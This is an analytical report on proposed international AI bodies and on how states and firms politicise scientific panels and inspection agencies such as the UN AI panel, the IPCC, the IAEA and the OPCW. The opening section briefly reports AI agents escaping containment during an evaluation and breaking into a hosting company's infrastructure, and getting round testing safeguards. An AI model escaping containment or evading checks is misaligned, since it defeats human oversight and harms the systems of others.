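# Four problems facing proposed international AI institutions: politicisation, participation, dual-use technology and changing scope

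## What the proposed international AI bodies would do

International AI institutions are bodies through which states would jointly assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), set safety rules for it and check that they are followed, or share access to it. Most exist only as proposals. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made a prominent proposal in a joint statement launched on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly.

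*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to submit their models to mandatory testing before release and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. The signatories want governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

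The signatories said action was needed now because AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. They named no cases, but several were public by then. In July, agents built by the US company OpenAI escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

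Twenty-two leaders signed at launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Much of the press wrongly reported "22 countries", but Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eleven of the 20 countries are European, not counting Türkiye; the others include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The Hindustan Times pointed out that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. Since most developers of the most advanced models are American or Chinese, the signatories were largely asking for control over technology that other countries' companies build. The statement is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify which capabilities would count as a threshold.

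Some technical terms recur in all such proposals. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run a model, and they measure training compute in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. A threshold is a measurable level, such as an amount of training compute or a tested capability, above which a rule applies.

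### Four models of an international body

Three years before the Call for Control, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered what such institutions might look like in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. They identified eight functions before turning to organisations. Four concern science and technology: safety research, expert consensus on opportunities and risks, the development of frontier AI, and the distribution of access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as compute. In 2023 existing bodies performed only a few of these functions. For example, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, had begun to work on consensus, and American, Japanese and Dutch export controls restricted China's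 access to AI chips and the machines that make them.

Ho and colleagues then sorted the functions into four model institutions, each with precedents in other fields and each with its own difficulties.

| Model | Function | Precedents | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC); the equivalent panels on biodiversity and ozone | Politicisation; a thin body of research |
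| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them, possibly monitor compliance | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO); the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA); the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering | Getting states to participate; speed; scope |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire advanced AI and give more countries access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the Global Fund against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Dual use; lack of infrastructure and training in the countries it serves |
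| AI Safety Project | Carry out joint technical research on AI safety | The particle physics laboratory CERN; the fusion experiment ITER | Access to companies' models; drawing researchers away from those companies |

The Commission would write assessments and leave rule-making to other bodies. Ho and colleagues considered its aim worthwhile in most circumstances but doubted that it would succeed. One reason was that research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce, whereas the IPCC assessment that was current when they wrote had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 scientific papers. The Commission might therefore have to stimulate research before it could summarise any, for instance by holding conferences and publishing research agendas.

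The other reason was politicisation, meaning that particular states or firms influence a body's findings, appointments or decisions more than its founding rules allow. When governments nominate the experts, as they do for the IPCC, an established discipline limits how far politics can influence the findings. AI risk had no such discipline in 2023. Broad membership would make the Commission more legitimate but agreement harder to reach, and Ho and colleagues thought that smaller, less formal advisory panels might be needed instead because AI was developing so quickly.

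The Governance Organization would have two jobs. The first is to write standards and help national regulators apply them, which would reduce friction between national regimes. The second, much harder job is to monitor compliance, and states are less likely to accept more intrusive monitoring. The least intrusive option is for states to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. ICAO and FATF go further and examine whether a country has adopted the recommended rules and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. The most intrusive option would be to detect and inspect large data centres, partly on the model of the IAEA's safeguards, the accounting and inspections the agency uses to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

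Participation is therefore a bigger problem for this model than for the others, because standards have an effect only where states adopt them. International standard-setting is also slow. A small group of like-minded states could move faster, but it may find it harder to bring in the rest later. The Organization would also have to decide which systems its rules cover, since billions of people already use AI every day and only some systems pose a global risk. It would have to keep revising that decision, because a model at the frontier one year may be outdated and widely available the next.

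The Collaborative would be a partnership of states and companies. It could buy access to existing models or pay for the development of new ones, and supply them to countries the market serves badly. Gavi similarly negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries. Ho and colleagues also described a more ambitious version, which they called speculative. In this version, the Collaborative would control powerful models on behalf of a coalition of states, offer access as a reward for accepting safety rules, and use them for protective work such as repairing security flaws in critical infrastructure.

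That last example shows why dual-use technology, which can be used for good or harm, is such a problem for this model. An AI system that can find security flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Ho and colleagues proposed strict limits on the movement of weights, and thought it might be necessary to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. Both measures reduce the access the Collaborative exists to provide. They were also unsure that access would help poorer countries much without schooling, infrastructure and local businesses able to use the technology, so other forms of development aid might achieve more.

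The AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together and give them engineers, large amounts of compute and access to companies' models. Companies would have good reason to hesitate, because a researcher with deep access might copy a model's weights, clone the model by collecting its outputs, or learn enough about its design and training to reproduce it. Matching access to the task would partly address this risk. Researchers who design tests for dangerous capabilities can often work through a controlled online service. Those who study a model's internal workings need the weights, but an older, less sensitive model may be enough. If safety research goes best close to where new models are built, a separate institute could also weaken it by hiring the best researchers away from the companies. Joint appointments would reduce this problem.

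Three of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI, and another combined a university post with contract work for OpenAI. The rest came from universities and research centres. Two of the four models depend on agreements with leading AI developers, companies like those that employed some of the authors. This does not make the analysis wrong, and the paper discusses each model's weaknesses openly. Ho and colleagues called their list of functions non-exhaustive and did not claim that their grouping was the most promising. They expected that a single body might combine several models, or that one model might support another. For example, access to the Collaborative's technology could become a reward for states that accept the Governance Organization's standards.

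The institution in the Call for Control is closest to the Governance Organization, since both would set standards and deal with verification. It would also convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, which is not among the eight functions of 2023. This requires someone to measure capabilities in a way that governments trust. Currently, developers largely do this themselves. OpenAI, for example, rates its own models against cybersecurity thresholds that it calls High and Critical.

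Five days after the launch of the Call, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. According to Biometric Update, he pointed to the ITU as an example for technical standards and to the IAEA for verification, two jobs that call for different institutions. He would begin more modestly, with scientific cooperation on comparable testing methods and the reporting of incidents across borders. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration supporting negotiations on such a convention. It remains open whether countries would have to recognise each other's evaluations, and whether an international body would have enforcement powers.

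### What exists in December 2026

The UN already has a body similar to the Commission, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the technology and its risks. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by a vote. The panel described the Hugging Face incident as "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control over AI. The UN also runs the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a discussion forum whose next meeting is due in May 2027. A Russian draft resolution supporting both bodies passed a General Assembly committee in a divided vote in November and goes to the full Assembly in December, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru (*Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте*, 2026).

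Several governments have set up national institutes to evaluate advanced models, and since November 2024 an international network has linked these institutes so that they can compare methods. The ITU is writing security standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Its work items on agent security grew from eight to 25 within a year. Such standards can specify how an agent identifies itself and what records it must leave, but governments still have to decide who must follow them and who checks compliance. Neither the network nor the ITU can inspect a company's data centre or stop the release of a model.

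The United States and China also talk directly. In September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November. China's commerce ministry regards an exchange during the September trade talks as the first session, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), while the US administration spoke of holding the first talks in November.

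The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next session, but it is unconfirmed whether that session took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. The incident channel also lacks detail. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked how the text defines an incident and who would staff each end of the line. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

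On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with "independent and credible oversight", as The Times of Israel reported in *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). His call at the close of the summit was weaker and asked states only to begin discussions, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. France, which did not sign the Call for Control at its launch, used the summit to promote a separate text, the Paris Call for AI Security, whose signatories include heads of AI companies.

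Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the one-year deadline. The General Assembly plans an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December, to build political support for the Global Dialogue in May.

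## Politicisation of scientific panels

The UN's scientific panel on AI can influence governments only if they believe its findings, and they have less reason to believe findings that they suspect a rival state helped to write.

Governments create these bodies and may legitimately direct much of their work, so influence by a state or firm counts as politicisation only if it goes beyond what the body's founding rules allow. When the General Assembly set up the AI panel, it restricted the panel to non-military matters, so the panel does not assess autonomous weapons. This was a political choice, but the Assembly had the authority to make it and made it openly. It would be politicisation if a government later pressed the panel to drop a civilian topic because the findings embarrassed that government.

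Honest scientific disagreement can look like politicisation from the outside. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites American research finding that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, and Danish data showing almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. Experts who weigh these results differently may simply disagree about labour economics, whatever their nationality.

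Firms, as well as states, can politicise a panel, through industry capture. A company has no vote in the General Assembly, but it may employ panel members, pay for their research or hold data that nobody else can obtain. Industry capture needs separate attention because rules about how states nominate experts do not prevent it.

A rule of thumb for telling these cases apart is to ask whether the appointment or finding would be the same if it favoured a different state. This test is our own suggestion, not one from the literature. If a government objects to an expert with ties to a rival's ministries but accepts one with the same ties to an ally's, the ties are probably not its real concern. The same test applies to suspected capture, with companies in place of states. It can rarely settle a case, because nobody can rerun a decision with the names changed. It also misses any distortion that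 suits all governments equally, such as a shared preference for mild wording.

### How states and firms can influence a panel

Governments have their first opportunity to politicise a scientific panel when they write its mandate. The UN General Assembly set the AI panel's mandate in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. According to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the June 2025 draft was less detailed than earlier versions and added a requirement that the panel's summary report be non-prescriptive.

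In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke attributed the resolution's vagueness to political expediency, since governments could not agree on fuller principles. Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The resolution leaves open, for example, how the panel should adopt its rules of procedure. At the IPCC and IPBES, the UN-backed panel on biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The AI panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out the panel's rules themselves. States therefore lack a formal means of control, but politicisation also becomes harder to prove, because there is no agreed rule for judging anyone's conduct.

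The choice of experts is the next opportunity for politicisation. The resolution required the Secretary-General to hold an open call and draw up a list of 40 candidates, whom the Assembly would appoint. He had to consider nominations from states, but could pick no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation and no UN employees. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in nominations and some administrative guidance over the panel. Oweke recalled that richer countries fervently opposed any channel for government influence.

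Both sides wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies. Even so, four of the 40 members work mainly for big US technology firms. The limit of two members per employer does not cap the total number from the industry.

Money is another possible source of influence. The panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the panel for not publishing the amounts, any conditions attached or any declarations of its members' interests, but stressed that this was not evidence of capture. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC collects them confidentially and has a standing committee review them. Tucker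 and colleagues also proposed pooled funding, so that no single government's money pays for a particular output. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the outlet that published the article has itself received Omidyar money.

UN agencies also have their own interests. Oweke described them as competing for mandates and donors' money, and wrote that governments did not want to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat. As a precaution, the staff who help draft and edit the panel's reports come from the UN University and answer to the panel on matters of substance. An agency's self-interest falls outside the definition of politicisation because an agency is neither a state nor a firm, but it could affect a report in much the same way.

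An AI panel's greatest weakness is its access to data. Many countries run their own weather stations and satellites, but AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own systems. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledged that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that developers largely design the methods used to evaluate their models. A state with authority over those companies can also restrict access. Tucker and colleagues recounted that in June 2026 a US export-control directive compelled the American developer Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days. Researchers abroad who were studying those models would have lost access to them.

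### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

Governments may also have a say over the finished text, and the IPCC gives them more than most panels do. Governments help define the questions, nominate authors and review drafts. The authors work in separate groups on physical science, impacts and mitigation. They rely mainly on peer-reviewed research and write the full report. Each report also has a summary for policymakers, which is the part most politicians read. Representatives of 195 member states must approve this summary line by line. They may propose amendments, but these must be consistent with the full report. A full cycle takes five to seven years.

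In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the IPCC's summary on mitigation, or ways of cutting emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who co-led the chapter on international cooperation, described the session in an open letter, *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). He wrote that delegates agreed on the section about international cooperation only after removing almost three quarters of its text, including nearly all the examples. Because one country's dissent could hold up the whole summary, delegates cut some sentences when only one or two governments objected. Governments also removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, which were sensitive because states were then negotiating who should cut emissions under what became the Paris Agreement. The full report kept the deleted material.

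Whether these deletions were politicisation depends on the test applied. The governments that objected to the income groups had an argument, since any way of sorting countries suggests something about who is responsible. Under the rule of thumb, what matters is whether they would have accepted a grouping that put more of the burden on others. Under the definition, the deletions may not count, because the IPCC's rules give governments the right to approve the summary, and leaving a sentence out does not contradict the underlying report. Since the consistency rule keeps out false statements but does not prevent the removal of true ones, a summary can mislead readers even when the procedure operates exactly as its founders intended.

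Defenders of line-by-line approval accept some loss of content in return for governments' commitment to the findings. A government that has approved a finding word by word cannot easily dismiss it later in negotiations. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) credited the IPCC's political backing with getting its findings directly into national and international policy. They also thought the process of reaching agreement was valuable because many of the same officials take part in other negotiations.

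The opposing view is that governments use approval to delete what they dislike. Pouget and colleagues noted accusations that the IPCC had made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise, and Oweke wrote that approval had become steadily more difficult as climate change became more politicised. The two views are compatible because approval commits governments only to the text that remains. Its value therefore depends on how much they remove and whether readers can find the removed material elsewhere.

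Before the Assembly settled the AI panel's mandate, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an intermediate arrangement in which an expert committee would write the annual report and an advisory council would review and annotate it. Objections would appear beside the findings without replacing them.

### The vote on the UN panel's members

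More than 2,600 people were candidates for the AI panel's 40 seats. According to the news agency AP, Secretary-General Guterres said he chose the members after an independent review by the ITU, UNESCO (the UN's education and science agency) and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Most of the people on his list were AI specialists, but it also included others, such as the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa.

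The General Assembly would normally have appointed the panel's members without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States requested one. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

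The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, as part of a wider American rejection of global AI governance. No change to the membership would have answered that objection. She also complained that the UN had selected the members in a "non-transparent way". This complaint has some force, because a review by UN agencies is unlikely to reassure a government that distrusts the UN. She also warned against bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, but the panel's membership gives little support to this concern. The United States has two members, the same number as China and the maximum for any country.

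Ukraine supported the creation of the panel but objected to Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member. Its representative said that, according to the available information, Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The vote was on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject Neznamov without withholding its support from the other 39 members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records both Ukraine's objection and Mexico's regret that a state had called the vote.

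Ukraine is at war with Russia, so it had its own interest in objecting, but the principle behind its objection is sound and would apply to any member. The four members from US technology firms also have employers with a stake in the panel's findings, yet no objection to them appears in the UN's account of the debate. Without published declarations of interest, people outside the panel cannot apply the principle equally to all members.

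Uruguay replied to the United States on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries. Its representative regretted the vote and repeated the bloc's demand for international frameworks that give developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. She argued that well-governed AI could improve public services and widen access to education and health care. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building, which helps countries develop their own skills and infrastructure, as a core issue. This was a legitimate attempt to influence the panel's agenda, because China made the request in public and the panel could refuse it.

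Britain made the most practical suggestion, urging the members to agree on and publish their procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

### The panel's first assessment

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Its members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. They had full discretion over the content of the report, which describes its findings as a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point.

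The panel's central conclusion is that AI capabilities are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Policymakers therefore face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma, because they lack good evidence to act on now but may act too late if they wait for it. The panel found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems and no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions. It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

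The panel also reported that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. The panel warned that such concentration could weaken democratic accountability. These findings are awkward for the United States and China, which have the most members on the panel, so their inclusion is modest evidence that neither country controlled the text.

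The panel declined to answer several other questions. It could not say whether AI's effect on individual tasks would add up to faster growth for whole economies, or how far AI had raised the risk of an engineered pandemic. It counted over 40 types of governance instrument but found little evidence of how well they work.

According to Mila, the Quebec research institute founded by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Guterres used the launch to urge leaders to act together on the shared evidence without delay. Mila also said that Bengio and his co-chair, Ressa, presented the report as a common baseline for governments. In China, Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praised the degree of scientific consensus.

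Tucker and colleagues distrusted that consensus. They argued that the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as agreement, yet the report smooths over the differences to be expected among 40 experts from many disciplines. This criticism is only partly fair, because the report does set out conflicting research, for instance on employment, and lists questions that science cannot yet answer. But it does not show where the members themselves disagreed or how they settled the wording. Five months after Britain's request, Tucker and colleagues were still calling for a published method.

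They also found it inconsistent for the panel to criticise developers for testing their own models and then rely on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or groups close to them. They asked why frontier AI and catastrophic risk received more attention than the harm existing systems already do, and wrote that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* pointed out that when the UN Security Council discussed AI in September, Bengio, one of the best-known advocates of AI safety, was the only speaker from outside industry apart from the states' own representatives. It suggested that the Council could have invited Ressa as well.

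Other critics saw political choices in the report's wording. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argued that the report's definition of AI omits the people who design and train the systems, and that this attempt at neutrality is itself political because it obscures who is accountable. The advocacy group Manushya Foundation objected that comparisons between states hide the private companies that actually benefit. Neither criticism describes a government changing a finding, and the second is weakened by the report's section on the concentration of AI in a handful of firms.

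In the autumn, the panel's first thematic report, on AI agents, urged governments to introduce protections without waiting for science to explain fully how accidents might happen, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*. The panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Saying that delay carries risks fits that mandate, but urging governments to act comes close to a recommendation. Such wording could strengthen the case of a government that already accuses the panel of overreach. Thematic reports also undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual ones, as Oweke noted. The first comprehensive annual report is due in 2027, in time for the second Global Dialogue in May.

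### The International AI Safety Report

Another group attempted such an assessment before the UN panel. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, commissioned a report on the risks of advanced AI and appointed Bengio as chair. Britain set the procedures on its own and gave the chair full editorial control. An advisory panel with representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment on drafts and record dissent.

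Ireland's representative thought the tone of the May 2024 interim version "excessively negative". The report recorded this opinion in a brief dissent, but the chair kept control of the text. Under the IPCC's rules, Ireland could have held up the summary until the other governments changed the wording.

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025. Its team published two shorter updates that October and November, because a yearly report could not keep up with new models. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), reports that over 100 experts contributed and again had full discretion over the content. This time 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser.

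This arrangement is quick and makes it hard for any government to delete a finding, but Pouget and colleagues identified weaknesses in the first version. The report covered only general-purpose AI and only its risks, although many countries care at least as much about the benefits. Few states took part, and most were rich. The writers used only published sources and could not consult companies' confidential data. Because the chair has so much editorial power, the report's impartiality also depends heavily on him, and a single government chose him.

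The two assessments are closely connected. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report on the evidence dilemma and on developers' control over safety testing. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

### Unsettled science and the case for separate reports

The UN panel's experience partly supports the worry of Ho and colleagues, Bengio among them, that AI has no established discipline to protect its experts from politics. The panel's preliminary report has 386 references, many of them preprints or companies' own documents, whereas an IPCC assessment draws on 14,000 papers. The panel had only three months, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, where studies are few and disputed, the choice of experts affects the conclusions more, and states have more reason to fight over appointments.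 The complaint that the report reflects the interests of its best-known members is to be expected in such a field.

But the Berlin dispute suggests that an established science offers less protection than the argument implies. Climate research was mature in 2014, and governments deleted inconvenient passages anyway. The research did help afterwards, because the full chapters still contained the deleted material and their authors could show the public what was missing. If governments removed a finding from an AI summary, there might be no comparable chapter behind it, especially if a company had supplied the evidence in confidence.

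The UN's committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, is a closer precedent for the AI panel than the IPCC. The General Assembly appoints its scientists, and governments supply data and comment on drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues thought this arrangement would work less well for AI. It suits UNSCEAR partly because radiation science is fairly stable, the committee does not address economic benefits or safety standards, and it has only 31 member countries. The AI panel has a similar design but none of these advantages.

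A paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace after a workshop with Oxford researchers proposed dividing the work between two reports. The UN would produce a broad assessment of AI's risks and benefits every few years, with member states closely involved in the writing, much as at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write an annual report on the risks of advanced AI, under a different host and with little government input beyond the choice of questions. The UN could draw on the annual report and lend it political weight, but neither report would have to wait for the other. Governments could therefore influence the UN assessment without being able to delay or weaken the scientists' report as well.

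Pouget and colleagues advised against a purely scientist-led process at the UN because they feared it would water down the discussion of risk and still fail to win governments' support. A year later, the General Assembly created a panel very close to what they had advised against. So far the first fear looks misplaced, since the panel's critics complain of too much emphasis on catastrophic risk. The second is better supported, because the United States, which has the most computing power, voted against the panel. However, the United States denied that the UN had any competence in the matter, so a right to approve the text would probably not have changed its vote. That right would have allowed it to block findings in a body it opposed.

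The annual report also needs a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues considered the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies. The institutes had technical skill but represented few countries. The OECD had experience but was unlikely to include China as an equal partner. The Science Council raised fewer political concerns but had unreliable funding. The British government's AI Security Institute was still the secretariat for the 2026 edition of the Safety Report.

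## Politicisation of bodies that make rules and inspect

States have more reason to interfere with a body that can formally find that they have broken a treaty than with one that only writes scientific assessments. A government can ignore an assessment more easily than a finding of a violation, which other states can use to justify sanctions or even an attack.

Politics is also part of the procedure at both the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Inspectors can report that nuclear material is missing or that a soil sample contains a nerve agent, but government representatives vote on whether this amounts to a breach. The founding treaties let members vote along political lines, so politicisation here means going around the rules to influence the inspectors, the director or the evidence.

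### How states can put pressure on an inspecting body

Seats on the governing board are an obvious target for politicisation. The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. Under the agency's statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, then the most advanced country in each region not represented among those ten. In practice this fills 13 seats, and a conference of all members elects the other 22.

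The Board decides which states meet the technical criterion of being "most advanced". In 1977 it gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had by far the continent's most developed nuclear industry, because the majority wanted to isolate the apartheid government. Their cause was just, but the decision counts as politicisation because they replaced the statute's technical test with a political one.

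States also care who runs the agency, because the director manages the inspectors and signs their reports. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, who had publicly doubted American claims about Iraq's nuclear programme before the 2003 invasion. The Washington Post had reported that US officials were searching intercepted phone calls for material to use against him. The United States found no allies for its campaign, and the Board reappointed him.

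Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must not take instructions from any government, but the country they inspect can refuse individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said these inspectors made up about a third of the agency's most experienced team for Iran. A similar right could do more damage in AI. Few people can examine a frontier model competently, and many of them work for American or Chinese companies. A government that refused a rival's nationals might therefore exclude most of the qualified candidates.

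The IAEA and the OPCW have different rules on who can order an inspection. The IAEA needs a state's agreement to carry out a special inspection, which goes beyond the routine ones. Its Board can declare access essential and urgent, but when North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, the agency could only report the refusal to the UN Security Council. Under the chemical weapons treaty, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any other, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. This makes it hard for an accused state's friends to protect it, but also makes it easy to harass a rival or probe its industrial secrets, which would be a serious worry for AI companies. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

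Finally, members can withhold money. In 1982 the United States walked out of the IAEA's annual conference after delegates rejected Israel's credentials, and suspended its participation and payments for several months. The UN is also short of cash. According to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts*, members owed a record $1.57 billion to the regular budget at the end of 2025, and Guterres warned that the organisation could run out of money by July 2026. The United Nations reported that the 2026 budget of $3.45 billion largely follows his proposal to cut funds by 15% and staff by almost 19%. An AI inspectorate that depended on this budget would be vulnerable if any large contributor paid late, whether or not the delay was meant as pressure.

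### The IAEA's referral of Iran

In 2003 IAEA inspectors established that Iran had hidden nuclear work from the agency for many years. The agency's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board waited while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, and reported the case to the Security Council in February 2006, by 27 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions.

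Iran called the referral political, and Iran's defenders could cite the case of South Korea, which admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. The South Korean experiments were tiny, and the government cooperated once it had disclosed them, whereas Iran had concealed a large programme. But South Korea was also an American ally, and the Board had no published standard for how serious a breach must be before it refers a state.

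India's vote also raised suspicion. In January 2006 the US ambassador in Delhi, David Mulford, said publicly that a planned US-Indian nuclear deal would fail in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. India voted for the referral and said the decision was its own. No rule forbids a member from considering a trade deal when it votes, so this falls outside the strict definition of politicisation. But because members can vote for such reasons, the size of the majority is a poor measure of how many governments the evidence convinced.

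After the referral, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information. The IAEA could still visit the sites Iran had declared, including the enrichment plant at Natanz, and report how much uranium Iran enriched there, but it was much less able to determine whether Iran had secret sites. The Security Council imposed sanctions from December 2006, and inspectors regained wider access only with the 2015 nuclear deal.

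The Board found Iran in non-compliance again on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Iran accused the IAEA of providing a pretext for the attack and suspended cooperation, and the agency withdrew its inspectors in early July. Some returned to the Bushehr power plant in August, but not to the enrichment sites that Israel and the United States had bombed. Israel had prepared its attack long before the vote, so the finding is very unlikely to have caused it. But governments deciding whether to admit AI inspectors may well remember that the attack came a day after the finding.

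### The OPCW's dismissed director and its power to assign blame

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director in 1997, and its members unanimously gave him a second term in 2000. Less than two years later, the United States, which paid 22% of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and demanded his removal. Bustani said the United States wanted him out because he had been trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there and weakened the American case for war.

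A motion of no confidence in Bustani failed in the Executive Council in March 2002, by 17 votes for, 5 against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called a special conference of all members, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The treaty has a procedure for appointing a director but none for dismissing one. In July 2003 the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies, ruled the dismissal unlawful. It found the stated reasons too vague and warned that such dismissals would leave officials open to political pressure. It awarded Bustani his lost salary and damages, but by then he had a successor.

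This is the clearest case of politicisation at either agency, because a court found that member states had exceeded their powers. The OPCW nevertheless continued to monitor the destruction of declared chemical weapons, oversaw the removal of Syria's declared stockpile in 2013 and 2014, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013. The harm to later directors' independence is harder to measure, because nobody can count the warnings that a cautious director decides not to give.

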